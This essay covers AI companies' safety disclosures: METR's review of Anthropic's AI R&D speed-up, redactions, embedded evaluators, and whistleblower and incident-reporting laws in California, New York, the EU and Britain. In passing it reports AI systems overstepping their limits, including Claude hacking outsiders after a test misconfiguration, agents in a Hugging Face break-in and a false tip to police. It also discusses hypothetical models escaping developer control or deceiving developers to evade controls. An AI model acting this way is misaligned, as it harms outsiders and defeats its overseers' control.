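A company can also disclose an incident but play down its meaning. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that earlier cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it hacked outsiders once it was there. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the company later retreated from the letter's claim. Dario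 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic stated in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga reported this to investors the same day in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had also written a private version of the report, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The private one gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

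METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, meaning that a year of work would produce what used to take nearly two years. The public sentence was true but gave the impression of a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for research that AI has accelerated. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's defence, its private estimate was uncertain and leaned slightly towards the models not having crossed it, but the company could have disclosed that uncertainty without revealing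 how it trains its models.

METR published this review on 5 November with its much larger *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held around 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa notes that the access went further than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

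Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. A speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

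METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

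Readers could not check most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made redactions and say where a finding depended on them. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

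METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. None of the four companies redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders publish evidence about whether their models misbehave than about how fast the companies themselves are progressing, perhaps because evidence of their progress is far more useful to competitors.

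The assessment changed minds even in redacted form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was puzzled by this, because people inside the companies had been warning loudly for months that AI was speeding up research. But he noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt had heard the same warnings as everyone else, but he still learned something new from an estimate by people who had seen the data.

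### What a share offering forces a company to say

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission that describes the main risks of investing. If the statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out something important that investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. This gives the company a legal reason to disclose risks, whereas tobacco companies kept quiet because an admission would have helped the people suing them.

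Anthropic had filed its statement by late October 2026. In an amended version on 10 November, eight days before its shares began trading, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated research. The policy applies whether a company-wide speed-up has already happened or is only expected. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

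This statement was much stronger than the one in August. The law on share offerings, METR's review, published five days earlier, or three more months of progress may have prompted it. The wording also avoided conceding METR's point that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

Investors can sue only over facts that matter to the value of their shares. A danger that would mostly harm people other than shareholders may not count, unless it would also bring lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Companies can also hide a real problem among dozens of hypothetical ones. Alphabet, which owns Google, discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. It told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead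 people if it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned investors that its models "could" escape from a test after one had already done so.

### Research that companies keep in-house

Much of what the public knows about AI's dangers comes from papers by the companies' own researchers, and some of them say it has become harder to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One current or former researcher told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper revealing vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security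 flaws and said it published them under a responsible disclosure policy.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research. The company said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had widened the team's scope.

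Neither case proves that a company suppressed a finding about danger. Employers routinely reject weak papers, and a researcher whose paper they reject may blame commercial motives. Outsiders would need the rejected drafts and the reviewers' comments to tell why a paper was rejected. In Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google, the paper came out anyway, so readers could judge the company's complaint about its quality.

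### Amodei's essays and the embedded evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards that would limit the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

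A month later, Anthropic described the arrangement in more detail in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It acknowledged that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR had started, Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio were also taking part, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks at the company but kept the power to require some redactions.

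Evaluators are free from editorial control, so Anthropic cannot rewrite their conclusions, but it can still remove the evidence for them. This is better than the arrangement for system cards, where the company may edit the text, but readers who doubt METR's judgement cannot check its conclusions against evidence that has been removed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

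The objection about power is sound, but the one about independence looks weaker since November, when METR publicly criticized Anthropic's wording and said the company might have crossed its own threshold. Still, outsiders cannot rule out that METR would have been even more critical if it did not need Anthropic's cooperation for the next assessment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the development of the most advanced AI. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports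 that he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", a charge that sceptics level at the whole industry. Anthropic's message does fit its commercial interests suspiciously well. Amodei argues that responsible companies pull others towards better practices, and do so more strongly when they are in the lead, so his argument for safety is also an argument for winning. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

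Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed and before he had anything to sell, which suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. A company advertising its models' power would also have little reason to disclose, as Anthropic did, that its safeguards had a hole in them for eleven months or that one of its models had wasted police time.

Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. It had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, delayed the release of Mythos, installed strict filters against biological misuse and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them. The six-week training delay could be the most expensive because, by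 Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot check whether the model would have been ready to train any earlier.

The charge is strongest against warnings that require no sacrifice, such as a signature on a statement about extinction. It is much weaker against executives who accept losses or publish their own failures. A warning can also be both sincere and good for business, in which case listeners can infer little from an executive's motive about whether the danger is real. They would learn more by asking whether the company has released evidence that others can examine.

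### Grounds for secrecy

Companies have several good reasons to withhold evidence, and the clearest is security. If OpenAI had published the flaw in Artifactory before anyone had fixed it, criminals could have used it against other companies that run the software. This reason no longer applies once a fix is available, usually within weeks.

The risk of misuse can last much longer. A test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon may reveal which questions draw out useful answers, and those questions would be dangerous to publish even after the model was fixed. But a company can publish the overall result, the number of people tested and how it scored them, and give the transcripts to officials with security clearance. So although the risk of misuse is a reason to leave out details, it is seldom a reason to conceal that a model did alarmingly well.

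Trade secrets are also legitimate property. Anthropic mentions information about its computing power and training, which competitors would want. But the company decides for itself what is commercially sensitive, and almost any bad news could qualify.

The argument about speeding up rivals is unusual because it appeals to safety. If faster AI research is the danger, a report that explains how to speed it up could increase that danger, much as warnings provoke a race in Ding's model. This is probably true of METR's most detailed evidence. The argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

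By November, METR was free to publish the 1.97 figure and the private remark that the speed-up might exceed two. This suggests that Anthropic could probably have included both in its own report from the start, since information too dangerous to publish in August is unlikely to have become harmless within three months.

A company can keep information from its rivals without keeping it from everyone. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and repeating that it could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

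Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, so it evidently trusted some outsiders to keep it confidential. It could reasonably worry more about politicians, because a member of Parliament who read out a secret in the Commons could not be sued for it. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would mean disclosure was no longer the company's decision.

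## The laws on AI whistleblowing and disclosure

On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most capable models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act also protects some employees who report a danger. A federal bill would protect many more, and New York and Europe have their own rules.

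A hypothetical case helps to compare these laws. A researcher in San Francisco tests a model that her company uses internally but has not released. She concludes that it could escape the company's control and shut down hospital networks, killing hundreds of people. Her managers have read her results and disagree. The company has followed its safety policy, told no lies and broken no law. She wants to tell the public.

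### What California requires companies to disclose

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card.

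The researcher's company doesn't have to publish anything about her model until it makes the model available to others. For internal models, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Her results may appear in a summary, but the company writes it.

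Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Few incidents count as critical, because most of the definition requires death, injury or the kind of harm the law classes as catastrophic. An incident can count without such harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

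The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' behaviour met that exception. Lawyers could disagree about whether it did. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly falls outside the definition.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach of these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than half of what OpenAI's British arm spent on its average employee in 2025.

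### Whom California protects

A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a danger to the right people, or use a contract to prevent the report. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher probably qualifies because she tests for such risks. An engineer who trained the model and noticed the same behaviour might not. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

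The danger must also involve a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The hospital case meets this test.

Bullock and Arnold described an imaginary company whose model could carry out cyberattacks for its users. They put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, so an employee who reported only the danger would have no protection under SB 53 unless many people were also likely to be hurt. But the company had misrepresented its test results, which SB 53 now forbids. Any employee, not just those who work on risk, could report that violation to the authorities under California's older whistleblower law.

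A covered employee may take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who covers the same risks and has the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The omission of evaluators matters after OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. The monthly update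 is useful because most of the whistleblowers in the American fraud lawsuits said their company had ignored their internal report.

If the company fires the researcher after a protected report, she has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This helps her when each side gives a different reason for the dismissal. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. She can recover her legal fees if she wins, but there is no reward for reporting.

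These rules would probably not have helped Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed in the month they took effect. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate. It would protect current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the country, whatever their job.

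The U.S. Senate bill covers reports of a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The researcher would need to reasonably believe that her managers had responded inadequately, not just that the model was dangerous. If they had tightened security and postponed the release, the company could argue that her belief was unreasonable.

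She could report to a regulator, the police, the Attorney General or someone inside the company with the power to act. She could also go to any member of Congress, who could question the company at a public hearing, but the bill would not protect her for speaking directly to the public.

The bill forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing whistleblowers, or blacklisting them after they leave. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful employee would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill doesn't mention unvested equity, which could be most of what an AI employee loses, so how much the employee recovered would depend heavily on whether judges counted it.

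No contract could remove these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could therefore no longer block a report to officials, but it could still forbid public criticism of the company, which the bill does not protect.

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this route gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for protecting contractors, though the original bill already did. In August, the bill and the amendment were still proposals, as was the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower protections. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December,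 so the amendment's fate may not be clear until then.

### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says that from 1 January 2027, developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents. Most of the final amendments brought the act closer to California's law. One important difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials could use that power to keep up with the technology without waiting for legislators.

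New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among the states for this reason. An engineer who doesn't work on risk may therefore have better protection in a company's New York office than in its San Francisco office.

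The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In November 2025 the office opened an encrypted tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. The Commission said at the time that from 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive would protect people who report breaches of the Act.

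The directive can protect someone who goes to the press. A worker who has reported to the authorities may speak publicly if the authorities don't take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. A worker may also go public immediately if they have good reason to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The signers of the 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for much the same order of steps.

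However, the directive covers breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the purpose of that law, and the researcher's company has done nothing illegal. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so she would probably have no protection even if she worked in Paris. If the model were already on sale and the company had concealed a serious incident, she might be able to go to a newspaper lawfully.

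British law may give more protection to staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can report a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The act can also protect a disclosure to the press if going public was reasonable and the worker is not seeking personal gain. Usually, the worker must have told the employer or a regulator first. A tribunal would have to decide whether it was reasonable to tell a newspaper about a danger that had appeared only in tests.

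### The White House accord

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

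President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

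The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board-level compliance review by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

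A voluntary accord can take effect sooner than a statute, and dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But none of these commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or protects an employee who talks to the auditor.

The government is also building its own reporting system. The task force that oversees the accord held its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders had warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is in charge of a system to give officials early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so for now a company that reports late risks the administration's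 displeasure but no specific penalty.

### Federal bills that could override state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte also co-sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so a politician can support both a single national rule and protection for employees who speak out.

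Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill in September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would test the models.

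A federal law that overrode only state regulation of AI development might leave California's whistleblower rules in place, because the state put them in its labour code, separate from the duties on developers. A broader law could remove them. If Congress removed them without passing something like S. 1792, the researcher in San Francisco would lose her right to report to the Attorney General a danger that breaks no law, and she would gain no federal right in its place.

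### Where protection stops

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Who could use them | Do they cover a legal danger? | Do they cover speech to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who work on critical risks | Yes, if catastrophic | No |
| S. 1792 | Proposed | Employees and contractors, current or former | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
| New York labour law | In force | Employees in any job | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
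| EU whistleblower directive | In force | Workers, contractors and former staff | Mostly not | Sometimes |
| British disclosure law | In force | Workers | Yes | Sometimes |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | No | No |

The researcher can safely take her test results to California's Attorney General. If she gives them to a newspaper, SB 53 will not protect her, and her company can sue her for breaching her non-disclosure agreement. Going to the newspaper could also weaken her protection for an earlier report to the Attorney General. In court, the company would need to prove that it had a separate reason to fire her, and the newspaper disclosure would give it one.

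She could instead give a general warning, but SB 53 doesn't protect that either. If she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, the company could still use it against her, because the law bars only contracts that prevent reports to the people it lists.

Legislators have a reason to protect reports to officials but not to the press, since officials can keep a dangerous detail secret and a newspaper cannot withdraw it once published. But the Attorney General may not understand the test or may have more urgent cases, and SB 53 sets no deadline for acting on an employee's report. The Attorney General may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not have to. The European directive handles this problem better because it eventually allows workers to speak publicly if officials fail to act.

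### Objections to these laws

The American rules partly address companies' worry about leaked trade secrets by limiting who may receive a report. California also exempts employees' reports from public records requests and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. A government office can still leak reports or be hacked, so an employee should send only what the official needs. S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts, and an employee who copied thousands of unrelated files might lose its protection.

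Another objection is that employees who expect to be fired for poor work will invent a danger and report it to protect themselves. Both SB 53 and S. 1792 require a reasonable belief, so an employee who invents a danger is not protected. Still, employers must meet the demanding "clear and convincing" standard of proof, and a company may sometimes pay to settle a weak claim. In the American fraud cases, larger rewards did not lower the overall quality of claims, and neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers a reward.

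The cost of complying is a weak argument against protecting employees because, as Bullock and Arnold point out, a ban on retaliation doesn't require a company to do anything before selling a model. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who usually emphasises innovation, reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53 that would have protected whistleblowers.

Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents costs money. A California Assembly analysis listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. The cost is small for a company that already publishes system cards, and the full duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. A rival that publishes less would have more to change, so Anthropic's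 support doesn't prove that the law would cost every company little.

### The record so far

There is no official count yet of how often people have used SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report annually on disclosures from covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. No one has used the RAISE Act because it has not taken effect.

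The first Californian figures will be hard to interpret. An absence of reports to the Attorney General would not show that there was nothing to report, and the total would leave out anyone who used only a company's anonymous channel. A low number of reported incidents would be just as ambiguous, because a company could suffer something as serious as the Hugging Face break-in and decide, perhaps correctly, that the law did not require a report.
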